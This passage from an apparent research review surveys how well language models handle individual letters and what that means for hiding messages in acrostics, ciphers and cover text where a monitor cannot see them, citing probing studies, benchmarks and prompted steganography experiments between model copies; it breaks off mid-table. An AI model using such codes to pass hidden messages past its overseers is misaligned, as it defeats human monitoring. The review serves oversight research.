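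Reasoning made a much clearer difference in the tests by Hou and colleagues, which cover practical tasks such as masking digits, reading maps made of characters and editing text keystroke by keystroke. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, correctly turned 86 percent of texts into typing logs but rebuilt none of the texts from their logs. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 95 percent right on the first task and 94 percent on the second. On the task of finding every difference between two grids of characters, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.97 out of 1.

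These are two different models, so the gains may not come from reasoning alone. A comparison of one model at two settings is more convincing. OpenAI's o4-mini judged diagonal lines on a board game drawn in characters correctly 42 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 97 percent at high effort. On the board-game task, it used an average of about 2,100 tokens at low effort and 13,000 at high effort. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters still did poorly when they reasoned. One 7-billion-parameter model did best on a task with biological sequences when it reasoned for about 2,000 tokens, and longer reasoning made its answers worse.

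Hou and colleagues found that the successful models split tokens into single characters in their written reasoning. A monitor could read that reasoning, so scores without written reasoning are a better guide to how well a model could handle characters while hiding its work.

### Current frontier models

No published benchmark appears to test the frontier models of late 2026 on letters inside words, whether with written reasoning, without it or with code tools. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. Dai and Fan asked 205 models to count the letters in rows of identical letters separated by commas. The median model usually gave the exact answer for rows of up to 50 letters, and the best model for rows of up to 627. Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, reached 317.

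The commas here keep the letters apart, so tokenization does not hide them. The models lost count, and their accuracy usually fell sharply within a narrow range of lengths. The separator still mattered a good deal, as one frontier model could count to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs.

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made no difference to the median limit, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with it. This is compatible with the large gains on Hou and colleagues' tasks, because a model can write out the letters of "strawberry" and refer back to each one, but in a row of identical letters it can't tell which letter a note refers to. Ordinary words are far shorter than 50 letters, so losing count is unlikely to be the main problem when a frontier model examines a single word. It could become a problem in a code that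 depends on positions across a whole page.

Anecdotes suggest that models continued to make letter errors in single words well into 2026. In April, the official ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry", but users soon found that it failed on "cranberry", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many Rs* (2026). In June, Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, reported that Google's AI Overview still found p's in "Google". These cases show that errors occur, but not how often. They also show why a correct answer about one famous word is poor evidence of a general skill, since a model can memorize that answer.

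CharBench and the counting test by Dai and Fan evaluated models without code tools. An AI agent that can run code could use a short program to handle the letters, although its commands may leave a record that a monitor can read.

### Which codes need which skills

Different codes require different letter operations, and models do some of these operations much better than others. The table pairs some places where a message could sit with the nearest benchmark task. The ranges come from different models and prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.

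| Where the message sits | What the model has to do | Nearest benchmark result |
|---|---|---|
| First letters of lines | Know how a word begins | 86 to 99% at spelling out texts, large models (Hou and colleagues) |
| Words with or without a certain letter | Detect a letter | 83 to 100% (Larni and colleagues) |
| Lengths of words | Measure a word | 70 to 100% (Larni and colleagues) |
| Number of times a letter occurs | Count a letter | 62 to 89% (*CharBench*) |
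| A fixed place inside each word | Locate a letter | 16 to 65% (*CharBench*) |
| Fixed places in a whole text | Track positions over a long stretch | 0 to 7% (Larni and colleagues) |
| Letters replaced according to a rule | Substitute letters | 32 to 98% on biological sequences, large models (Hou and colleagues) |

The first row probably understates how well models would handle an acrostic, since spelling a whole text correctly is harder than knowing the first letter of each line. Codes that depend on exact positions are much harder, especially if the positions run through the entire text. How hard it is to change letters by a rule depends on the rule. Replacing one DNA letter with its partner requires only a short list of pairs, while shifting letters along the alphabet also requires arithmetic. The models that Hou and colleagues tested got at most 43 percent of their cipher tasks exactly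 right.

A single score for "character skill" would predict little about which codes a model can use. In CharBench, Mistral-7B counted a letter correctly more often than Llama-3.3-70B (72 versus 62 percent) but found a letter's first position less often (21 versus 34 percent). Qwen3.6-27B gave the correct length of every string in Larni and colleagues' test when it reasoned, but got only 30 percent of the edit distances right.

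Training can also improve one operation without improving another. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes a model whose embeddings contain added information about each token's letters. This improved counting by 14.8 percent and locating letters by 5.9 percent, but the model could not reverse a single word and typically wrote it forwards instead.

Benchmark scores may underestimate how well a model handles characters when it writes its own cover text. A model can't choose the words in a benchmark, and some are rare, such as "osphresiology", which Gemma4-31B counted as having 14 letters instead of 13. When writing cover text, a model can keep to words it spells reliably, while a monitor must handle whatever words the text contains. This advantage is probably small, because common words tend to be easier for the monitor too.

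The scores may also overestimate a model's ability to hide messages, which requires getting many letters right in a text that still reads naturally. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had 15 models write texts under 1 to 12 rules at a time, such as avoiding a letter or using an exact number of words. GPT-5.5, the best of them, followed all the rules at once at least half the time when given up to six. Twelve of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Each model's failures on different rules were nearly independent, so its chance of following all the rules was roughly the product of its chances of following each one, as in the calculation for a ten-letter message.

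As more rules were combined, models' performance fell fastest on those that required keeping track of something while writing. Vasileva counts avoiding a letter among the few rules that did not get harder as others were added. A code that depends only on which letters appear may therefore work better than one that depends on lengths or positions when the cover text must also read naturally.

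## Where spelling knowledge sits in a model and how training changes it

Benchmarks record only a model's answers, so they can't show whether a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge or from a failure to use it. The difference matters for hidden messages because a model that knows how its tokens are spelled but fails to use that knowledge might need only a little practice to use a letter code. Without that knowledge, it would have to learn the spellings first.

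Researchers look for spelling knowledge with a method called probing. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often a few dozen. It first looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and each layer then turns the token's list into a new one, called a hidden state. To probe a layer, researchers record its hidden states for thousands of words and train a small separate classifier to predict some fact from them, such as a word's third letter. They then test the classifier on words left out of its training. If it does much better than guessing, the hidden states contain the fact in some form. That doesn't prove that the model uses the fact, and a powerful classifier may compute part of the answer itself.

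### The first letter and the rest

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, probed four models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Amber 6.7B) because smaller models had spelled too poorly in preliminary trials. The test items were single tokens of at least five lowercase letters, so the way the tokenizer split a word could not reveal any of its letters. Each prompt contained three solved examples, and the model had to write out the token's letters with spaces between them.

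All four models got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time. They did worse on each later letter but still got the fifth right more than 70 percent of the time. Llama 3 8B spelled 94 percent of its tokens correctly, while Amber spelled only 59 percent correctly.

Hiraoka and Inui then trained classifiers to read the letters from the embeddings alone. In three of the models, the classifier identified the first letter more than 80 percent of the time, but it did worse and worse on later letters. In Amber, it did poorly even on the first. So the embeddings contain mainly the first letter, and the model has to get the others from its later layers. When they probed layer by layer, the classifiers suddenly improved at a "breakthrough" point, a little before the middle of Llama 3 8B and later in Gemma. In the last layers of most of the models, the classifiers read the letters almost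 perfectly.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because for later letters Hiraoka and Inui took the hidden state from just before the model wrote the letter. When they probed for the k in "token", for example, the prompt already contained the t and the o. Any model that spells correctly must have the next letter ready at that point. The experiment therefore shows that models assemble a spelling as they write it, one letter per forward pass, but not that they have the whole spelling at once. This could explain why earlier research found that models can spell out a word but often can't name the letter at a given position.

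Codes that use first letters, such as acrostics, are therefore the easiest character-level codes for a model, because they need only the letter that its embeddings are most likely to contain. To get later letters, a model may have to write out the spelling, where a monitor could read it. However, the experiment only tested whether models could go from a token to its first letter, and writing an acrostic requires going from a letter to a suitable token. Accuracy of 94 percent would also be too low for a reliable code, since almost half of all ten-letter messages would contain at least one wrong letter.

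### Letter counts that models contain but don't report

Datta and colleagues tested letter counting in twelve models, which scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The models had only one forward pass to find each answer, because the prompt was an unfinished sentence about how many times a letter occurs in a word and the next token had to be the count.

Probing gave very different results. Datta and colleagues used linear classifiers, which only add up weighted numbers and so do little computation of their own. At the last token of the word, these classifiers recovered the count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, they did even better on single tokens, at over 90 percent in the early layers. Accuracy dropped below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Some of the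 information seems to get lost between the word and the answer, but much of it is still present at the end of the prompt.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the models' 33 percent, because the classifiers worked with a different set of counts, including zero. They may also have benefited from word length, since long words contain more of most letters. But they probably would not have done so well if the hidden states contained no information about the letters.

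The models defaulted to simple answer patterns instead of using this information. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, while the Llama models spread their answers roughly evenly over the possible counts. To find where these defaults emerge, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts a middle layer's hidden state into token probabilities as if the model stopped there. The final layer raised the probability of the default answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. They concluded that the last layers suppress a correct answer that earlier layers have already computed.

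Suppression is harder to establish than the presence of the count, because Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens only to prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts, the wrong number must be the most probable by the last layer, so its probability would rise at some point even without suppression. A second technique, activation patching, copies internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the answer changes. In Qwen2.5-3B, one component of the final layer made the answer worse when its values came from the prompt with the right count, which points to suppression. Patching found no component that specialises in carrying letter information from the word to the answer. That information seemed to be spread over many layers as weak signals.

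Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters behaved like those with 2 to 3 billion and did no better. Versions trained further to follow instructions scored about 40 percent, mostly because they now alternated between "1" and "2".

This seems to conflict with the benchmarks, in which larger models did better on several character tasks, but differences between the tests could explain the conflict. Larni and colleagues measured gains in newer models of up to 27 billion parameters, with four solved examples in the prompt. Their clearest gain was in measuring the length of a string, which does not require knowing its letters. *CharBench* did test letter counting, and GPT-4o did well on it, but the correct counts are unbalanced, so a habit of answering "1" raises a model's score. Datta and colleagues also warn that their results do not show how models far larger than the ones they tested behave.

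A single forward pass is a realistic condition for testing whether a model can use a letter count without writing out its steps. Under that condition, a code based on letter counts would be useless to all twelve models. But if the hidden states already contain the count, training might only have to teach the model to use it.

### Why models learn spelling late

Cosma and colleagues explain the weakness in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the letters of a token and X the text around it. Their mutual information is

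I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the letters and H(C | X) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. The token itself settles its letters completely, so anyone who could look inside it would have no uncertainty left. A language model sees only the token's number and the text around it, and people almost never mention which letters a word contains, because readers can see them. Cosma and colleagues therefore put the mutual information in ordinary text at close to zero. They compare spelling to common-sense facts, which are also rare in writing because everybody knows them.

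To study how models learn to handle characters, researchers trained small models of 10 million parameters on 12 letter tasks, such as removing every r from a sentence, and 7 word tasks, such as reversing the order of the words. The sentences consisted of random strings. Vocabularies ranged from 256 to 32,768 tokens, and all the long tokens in a vocabulary had the same length of 4, 6 or 8 characters. When a task changed a word's letters, the tokenizer split the result into single characters, so the model could learn what a token contained only by connecting it with those characters.

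The models learned the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. The delay was roughly proportional to √(V × k), where V is the number of tokens and k is the number of characters in each, so quadrupling the vocabulary would double the delay. This pattern fits percolation theory, which describes how a network suddenly becomes connected once it has enough links. Here the links are between tokens and their letters, and the model learns them gradually until it has enough to handle new cases.

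Some of the abruptness may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if a single character was off. When Cosma and colleagues switched to sentences from Wikipedia and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the plain model failed to learn the letter tasks at all during the training run.

The formula cannot predict when a commercial model will learn to spell, because such models are far larger and are trained on far more text. Vocabulary size is also only one influence on spelling. Of the models Hiraoka and Inui tested, Amber had by far the smallest vocabulary and spelled worst.

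The claim that ordinary text carries almost no information about letters also looks too strong. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small model on about 13 billion tokens of web text, then trained a classifier to predict from the model's embeddings whether a token contains a given letter. They compared only tokens of the same length, so that length could not help. The classifier scored 66.7 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. The same test gave 75.5 percent for GPT-2 and 84.0 percent for the larger GPT-J. For the small model, the classifier scored 80 percent on tokens of up to three letters and 62 percent on those of seven or more, which matches the difficulty models have with long tokens in *CharBench*.

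Sato and Sasano then altered the training text to find out where this information comes from. One source is the tokenizer. If it often joins t and h in one token, a token that ends in t will rarely come directly before one that begins with h, so the order of tokens carries some information about their letters. When Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the text at random, which destroyed all spelling, the classifier still reached 58 percent. When they used whole words as tokens on the same scrambled text, its score fell to exactly 50 percent.

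English spelling rules are another source. The letters "ck", for instance, rarely begin a word and tend to follow a short vowel. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano cut every word into pieces of three letters. The classifier scored 50 percent on the first piece of a word, which has no earlier piece to restrict it, and 80 percent on later pieces.

Meaning and grammar also help models a little with spelling. Many words that begin with "sl" relate to sliding, and many that end in "ed" are in the past tense. Removing such clues lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points in each test. The web text probably also contained word lists and spelling lessons, and Sato and Sasano could not rule out their effect.

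Both accounts can be right. A single sentence reveals little about spelling, but a model that reads trillions of tokens can collect many small clues. Still, scoring 67 or even 84 percent on a yes-or-no question about one letter is far from knowing how a word is spelled, so a model with only such clues would write letter codes poorly.

### Giving token models access to letters

If models spell poorly because their training rarely exposes what is inside each token, exposing it should help. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster et al., 2025) does this by randomly splitting some tokens during training. The training text might contain "example" as one token in one place and as "exam" and "ple" in another, so the model learns that both represent the same word. By default, the program attempts one split for every ten tokens.

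Sims and colleagues trained models of 50 million parameters with and without the random splits. They then fine-tuned all of them, with ordinary tokenization, on multiple-choice questions about letters, such as which of four words contains the most n's. The models that had seen split tokens soon answered almost perfectly, while those trained in the ordinary way never reached high accuracy. The gain also appeared in a model with 275 million parameters, and scores on standard language tests did not fall.

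Training with random splits also helped models that had already been trained. A model that had finished 30,000 steps of ordinary training needed only 2,000 more with random splits before it could learn letter questions. GPT-2 improved greatly after 7,000 extra steps with random splits, while the same amount of extra training with ordinary tokens had no effect. Models this small therefore needed training that linked tokens to their parts before they could learn from practice on letter questions.

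*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* adds spelling information directly to a model's token embeddings. It gives each of the 256 bytes (the units in which computers store text, one for each English letter) an embedding. For every token, it marks the embeddings of the first 16 bytes with their positions, adds them up, and averages the result with the token's usual embedding. This raised the letter-counting score of a model with about 900 million parameters by 14.8 points, but only to 27.4 percent, and the model still could not reverse words.

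The failure at reversal shows that a model can have access to letters without being able to use them well. To reverse a word, a model has to write the letters in an unfamiliar order, and the new embeddings change only what it reads. Similarly, better embeddings could help a monitor detect letters hidden in a text before they helped a writer put them there, although neither is likely to have much success with 27 percent accuracy.

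Cosma and colleagues tried a third approach, adding a small module of about a million parameters that gives each token access to its characters. Their models learned the letter tasks early in training, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

### Models that read bytes

The most radical change is to drop multi-letter tokens and have the model read bytes. Researchers usually measure the effect with *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether models can spell words and insert, delete, replace and swap letters. It also includes the same edits to whole words in a sentence, and in the original tests token-based models did far better on these than on the letter edits.

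*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparison. The researchers trained pairs of models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters, one reading tokens and the other bytes, on about the same amount of text. They then fine-tuned both on a mixture that included exercises like those in *CUTE*. The byte models averaged 99.2 to 99.9 percent on *CUTE*, and the token models averaged 69.9 to 80.8 percent. The table shows the results for the two largest models.

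| Task | Token model, English words | Token model, random strings | Byte model, English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a letter | 32% | 95% | 100% |
| Delete a letter | 41% | 99% | 100% |
| Replace a letter | 32% | 95% | 100% |
| Swap two letters | 18% | 90% | 100% |

The middle column is the most revealing. The token model could swap letters in a random string, which a tokenizer usually cuts into very short pieces, but mostly failed in an English word. It had learned the operation but lacked easy access to the word's letters. Length may explain part of this difference, since the sample string that Wang and colleagues give, "bdj", has only three letters. Their byte models also do more computation, because the same text is several times longer in bytes than in tokens. But extra computation is unlikely to explain a gap between 18 and 100 percent, since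 the token model scored about 99 percent on the same edits to whole words.

In *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), a byte-level model with 8 billion parameters got 99.9 percent on both spelling tasks and beat two token-based Llama 3 models by more than 25 points on the benchmark as a whole. Other byte models have done much less well. The one in *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) spelled better than a token model, at 97.3 against 91.5 percent, but both got fewer than 2 percent of the letter swaps right. They also failed at nearly all swaps of whole words, so they had evidently not learned what a swap is.

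In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of reading bytes from the effect of practicing with letters. They converted Olmo 3, a token-based model with 7 billion parameters, into a byte-level model called Bolmo. Their training data included 75 million tokens of letter exercises, about 0.04 percent of the total, and none of the exercises used words from the *CUTE* test. Bolmo scored 78.6 percent on *CUTE*, compared with 56.9 percent for the original Olmo 3. Olmo 3 reached 72.9 percent when they trained it further on the same data, so about three quarters of the improvement came without changing the tokenizer. Three earlier byte models, for which they report no such exercises, scored 51 to 54 percent, slightly below the original Olmo 3.

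The exercises taught more than the test format. Although they were all in English, they raised the token-based Olmo 3's score from 55 to 69 percent on a similar multilingual benchmark.

*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest conversion, which started from a much stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, reduced its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and continued training. Without written reasoning, the score on *CUTE* rose from 75.2 to 84.0 percent. Both versions spelled every test word correctly, but accuracy rose from 37 to 71 percent for replacing letters and from 21 to 44 percent for inserting them. So even a capable token model of late 2026 usually failed to replace or insert letters in a direct answer, although it could spell the words.

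With written reasoning, the two versions scored 89.4 and 91.2 percent. The token model could therefore make up for most of its disadvantage by working through the letters in writing, but a monitor could read that reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues' byte model also remained weak at handling Chinese characters. It got 25 to 37 percent right on tasks such as counting and locating them, up from 6 to 23 percent for the original model. Each Chinese character takes up three bytes, so the byte model still had to work out which bytes belong together. The conversion damaged other knowledge too, lowering the model's score at picking out Chinese characters that sound alike from 96.5 to 57.5 percent.

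The next table compares token and byte models on *CUTE* as a whole. The studies used different prompts and scoring rules, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

| Comparison | Letter exercises in training | Token model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | yes, for both | 80.8% | 99.9% |
| Minixhofer and colleagues, Olmo 3 and Bolmo | yes, for both | 72.9% | 78.6% |
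| Minixhofer and colleagues, original Olmo 3 and earlier byte models | none reported | 56.9% | 50.8 to 54.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 27 billion parameters, direct answers | none reported | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, with written reasoning | none reported | 89.4% | 91.2% |

The near-perfect scores required both bytes and exercises. Bytes alone gave a modest advantage or none, and exercises alone helped token models a good deal but left them well short of 100 percent. Weak spelling therefore results from how developers build and train a model. Changing either can reduce it, and changing both can nearly eliminate it on tasks like these.

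Byte models are still an exception. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all leading models relied on tokens, mainly because developers keep improving token models and byte models have not kept up. Speed is another obstacle, since the byte version of Qwen3.8 produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed on the same hardware. If developers switched to single bytes, letter codes would become easier. Sender and receiver could also no longer split the same text into different tokens, which is a problem for token-level codes, because a text can be split into single bytes in only one way.

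Letter exercises are a much more likely route, because they require few resources and developers have ordinary reasons to use them. Minixhofer and colleagues point out that poor character skills hold models back on computer code and biological sequences. A developer who added exercises to fix that could unintentionally make the model better at letter codes too. Anyone who counts on weak spelling as a safeguard would have to retest it after every round of training.

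## Prompted tests of ciphers and hidden messages

In a prompted test, researchers give a model instructions and perhaps an example, but no training for the task. If the model fails to pass on a coded message, the cause may be bad spelling, but the sender and receiver may also have used different codes, the cover text may have looked odd, or the model may have refused.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Motwani and colleagues ran an early set of such tests on GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released between 2019 and 2023. In one test, a model had to encode a text in a well-known code and then decode it. The codes were Base64, a standard way of writing computer data in 64 ordinary characters, and a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

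GPT-4 completed the round trip 92 percent of the time with Base64 and 54 percent with the Caesar cipher. GPT-3.5 completed one Caesar round trip in 100 attempts, and the other four models completed none with either code. The researchers named the code and didn't ask for cover text, so these failures can't be due to models disagreeing about the code or writing unnatural cover text.

GPT-4 did better with Base64 than with the Caesar cipher, although Base64 is harder to work out by hand. A Caesar cipher only requires counting along the alphabet. Base64 takes letters in groups of three, writes each group as 24 binary digits, splits these into four sets of six and looks up a character for each set. A model may not need to follow these steps, because the same group of three letters always produces the same four characters. Base64 is also common in web pages and emails, so a model can memorise many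 of these groups. A Caesar cipher has 25 possible shifts, most of which are rare in training data, so the model more often has to work letter by letter. Motwani and colleagues did not test this explanation, but later studies of the Caesar cipher did.

GPT-4 couldn't do shared-key encryption with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) unaided. In a published example, the model listed the steps and then declined to carry them out because, it wrote, they were beyond a text-based AI. This was probably true. The difficulty has little to do with spelling, because AES puts data through at least ten rounds of exact calculation and one slip ruins the result. When GPT-4 could run Python code, it generated a key and encrypted with it.

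Another test measured whether two copies of a model would choose the same code without communicating. At the default setting, two copies of GPT-4 named the same simple code 56 percent of the time, while the Llama models, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 agreed 6 to 12 percent of the time. GPT-4's rate fell to 22 percent, slightly below Mixtral's 26 percent, when each copy had to write a program for its code, and to 16 percent when the code had several steps. In the researchers' printed examples, the sender chose a form of AES and the receiver chose a Caesar cipher. That mismatch would make the exchange fail even if neither copy made a spelling error. Agreeing on AES would not have helped, since GPT-4 couldn't carry it out.

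### Why GPT-4 struggled with shifted letters

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied Caesar ciphers with every possible shift. They used seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into two tokens, so that differences in tokenization would not affect the results. The strings ranged from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

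GPT-4 scored zero for most shift sizes when it had to answer directly. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter per line, its average accuracy rose to 32 percent. It was nearly perfect when the task used numbers instead of letters but kept the same arithmetic. So it could do the calculation but had trouble applying it to letters.

GPT-4 made errors when shifting letters along the alphabet. Splitting tokens into letters was probably not the problem, since Prabhakar and colleagues had chosen strong models partly because those models rarely miscopied letters from the coded text. GPT-4 did better when the prompt listed each letter's position in the alphabet, but it still did best on the most familiar shift.

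Three things affected GPT-4's accuracy:

- **The probability of the answer.** With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 percent of the most common words but 26 percent of the least likely strings. With a shift of 4, the figures were 53 and 8 percent.
- **The familiarity of the shift.** A shift of 13 takes the most counting, whichever direction the model counts in, yet accuracy jumped there. Internet forums often use this shift to conceal puzzle solutions and spoilers, so it is common in training data.
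- **The number of steps.** Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, because going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. GPT-4 seemed to take the shorter route but sometimes counted in the wrong direction.

The first two effects suggest that GPT-4 relied partly on memory, because a model that only applied the rule would decode "mariner" and "xcbrouw" equally well. But memory can't explain all the results, since written steps also helped with unfamiliar shifts.

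GPT-4 often guessed the word instead of following its own working. For 55 of 100 common words with a shift of 13, it made at least one error in the written steps but still gave the right answer. Guessing did harm with unlikely strings. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 worked out every letter of 21 such strings correctly but gave a wrong final answer for 14 of them. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports more extreme cases, in which GPT-4 answered with well-known sayings instead of the decoded sentence.

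Whether a hidden message survives letter errors depends on its content. The receiver can work out what a common word probably is despite several wrong letters, but it can't recover a password or random key this way and may even "correct" it into something else.

Prabhakar and colleagues also told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place. Its accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers. GPT-4 therefore needed to write out the letters, where a monitor could read them too.

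### Reasoning models and newer ciphers

Reasoning models do much better on letter tasks, but their accuracy still depends partly on how likely the text is and how common the cipher is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. It decoded 92 percent of the most likely texts but 47 percent of the least likely. It did about equally well at the common shift of 13 and the rare shift of 12 when the texts were likely, but better at 13 when they were less likely.

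In the same study, o1 scored 100 percent at forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9 percent at forming them from the second. Earlier models did much worse on the second-letter version, and o1 needed far more reasoning tokens for it. Since the task was to read letters out of given words, the result is better evidence about receiving a hidden message than about sending one.

Sending a hidden message may be harder than reading one. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked GPT-4o to encode and decode 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. The table shows how often GPT-4o got every letter right.

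| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Encode English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Decode nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4o wrote out its letter-by-letter work only when decoding. But encoding is also harder because the correct output looks like gibberish, so the model can't use its knowledge of likely words to repair a mistake.

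GPT models made errors in applying ciphers even when they identified the rule correctly. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to list which letter stands for which before answering, all of its usable lists were correct, but it got only 10 percent of the English texts right with a shift of 6. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) similarly found that GPT models identified the pattern of another simple letter cipher but wrote out the text imprecisely.

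Musawi and Lu also asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to encode the same nonsense phrase five times. It failed every time, even though it could work out the right letters in its reasoning. In four of the five answers, the only mistake was two swapped neighbouring letters. One phrase is weak evidence, but this is the mistake one would expect if the model has trouble joining separate letters into tokens.

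More recent models have not fully solved letter ciphers either. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 16 models on a set of ten coded words in the second half of August 2026. Most models took the test daily and the others less often. The models had no tools and could return only the decoded word. Some codes had several steps or changed with a letter's position, and the answer could be deliberately misspelled to prevent guessing. On average, the models got roughly 50 to 60 percent right.

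Scores varied widely around that average. GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent across the four sets of text tasks, so it must have decoded at least 60 percent of the words, even if it made no mistakes on the other three sets. The scoring also marked a correct answer wrong if the model added any explanation. Anthropic's models often did this, so some of the failures were failures to follow instructions.

### Letting the model run code

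Musawi and Lu also asked GPT-4o to write a program for each Caesar cipher and then give the answer. Every program ran and produced the right result, even when GPT-4o's own answer was wrong.

Code also helps models encrypt numbers. In *Scales of AI Covert Communication*, a student project at MIT, Ding, Engels and Yang gave a sender and a receiver a shared secret number, which they used to encrypt and decrypt another number. Neither knew the other's method, and after each round they learned only whether the receiver had decrypted the number correctly. Models that could give their answer as a Python expression for a program to evaluate were up to 30 percent more likely to succeed. Two copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 40 percent without this help and 55 percent with it, and reached 95 percent after 20 rounds. The task involved no spelling, but the models had to calculate correctly and settle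 on the same method, and feedback helped them settle on one.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could find working attacks on encryption methods, which is much harder than applying a cipher. Five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the first-tier tasks in at least one of two attempts. Finding attacks is a different skill from hiding a message, but these results show that GPT-4's failure with AES is weak evidence about what current agents can do. The researchers couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work. A low score in such a test could therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill.

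### Putting the message into ordinary text

Even a perfectly encoded Caesar cipher looks like gibberish, so hiding the message takes a cover text as well.

Motwani and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 pass a secret word this way, and the pair succeeded without detection in 26 percent of runs. But both copies had background information that the monitor lacked. In the published example, the sender hinted at the word's meaning instead of spelling it, which required a good vocabulary but no skill at spelling.

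Another experiment let OpenAI's o3-mini choose its own code. The model had to hide a short message in an innocent text, using a list of numbers as a shared key and no code tools, while a second model checked the result for anything suspicious. o3-mini never refused, but it often chose a simple cipher that changes individual characters and made mistakes in the calculation. It also often hid the message with a very basic method, such as an acrostic. In many cases it ignored the key, so anyone who worked out the method could read the message.

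The receiver sometimes failed to work out which method the sender had used, but it rarely made decoding mistakes once it had. The experimenters suspected that likely words helped the receiver, as they helped GPT-4 with the Caesar cipher. They named weak text manipulation without tools as one of the largest obstacles. They used o3-mini itself to sort the failures by cause, so the breakdown is only a rough guide.

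The experiment mainly tested whether a model can use its own parameters as a private channel, sending messages that only a copy of itself can read. When the key was the list of numbers, the channel wasn't private, because models from DeepSeek and Google decoded o3-mini's messages as well as o3-mini did. When the models had to invent their own key, GPT-4.1 decoded about half of its own messages and other models decoded fewer of them. After extra training that made one particular key more likely, no other model could decode GPT-4.1's messages. The advantage of being a copy came from guessing the same key, not from any shared way of spelling.

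In other preliminary tests from 2025, researchers prompted proprietary models to hide messages. With a payload of 24 bits, about as much information as five random letters, the models reached up to 65 percent "undetected accuracy", which is the share of messages that the receiver recovers and the monitor misses. The score doesn't distinguish messages the receiver failed to recover from messages the monitor caught. The models did much better when the prompt gave them an explicit method, so part of their difficulty was probably in devising a code.

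In their final test, Ding and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash hide messages of different sizes in a summary of *Moby-Dick*. Another copy of the model suggested codes and improved them using scores for the summary's quality and how suspicious it looked. The receiver recovered a one-bit message 91 percent of the time, and success fell steadily as the messages got larger.

A single bit is easy to get right, since a guess is correct half the time. Ding and colleagues suggest that a sender could repeat a one-bit scheme to send longer messages. If errors were independent, though, all ten bits of a ten-bit message would arrive correctly only about 39 percent of the time without added redundancy.

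The models mostly proposed codes based on wording. Codes based on wording or formatting worked better than codes based on how often words or characters appear, because the models often miscalculated the frequencies. This supports the view that a model with poor character skills can turn to other kinds of code. But Ding and colleagues had Gemini classify the codes, and they did not run a controlled comparison in which each type carried the same payload.

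### Separating the sender's errors from the receiver's

Most of these tests only record whether the hidden message was recovered. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, also used a program to check what each text contained. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini hide short phrases in answers to ordinary requests. Each model wrote 400 texts in each of six codes, for a total of 7,200. The prompt named the code, and each model then tried to decode its own texts.

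Two of the codes were acrostics, one using the first letter of every sentence and the other using the first letter of every second sentence. The table shows how many of the 400 texts had every letter in the right place.

| Model | Every sentence | Every second sentence | Too few sentences for the second code |
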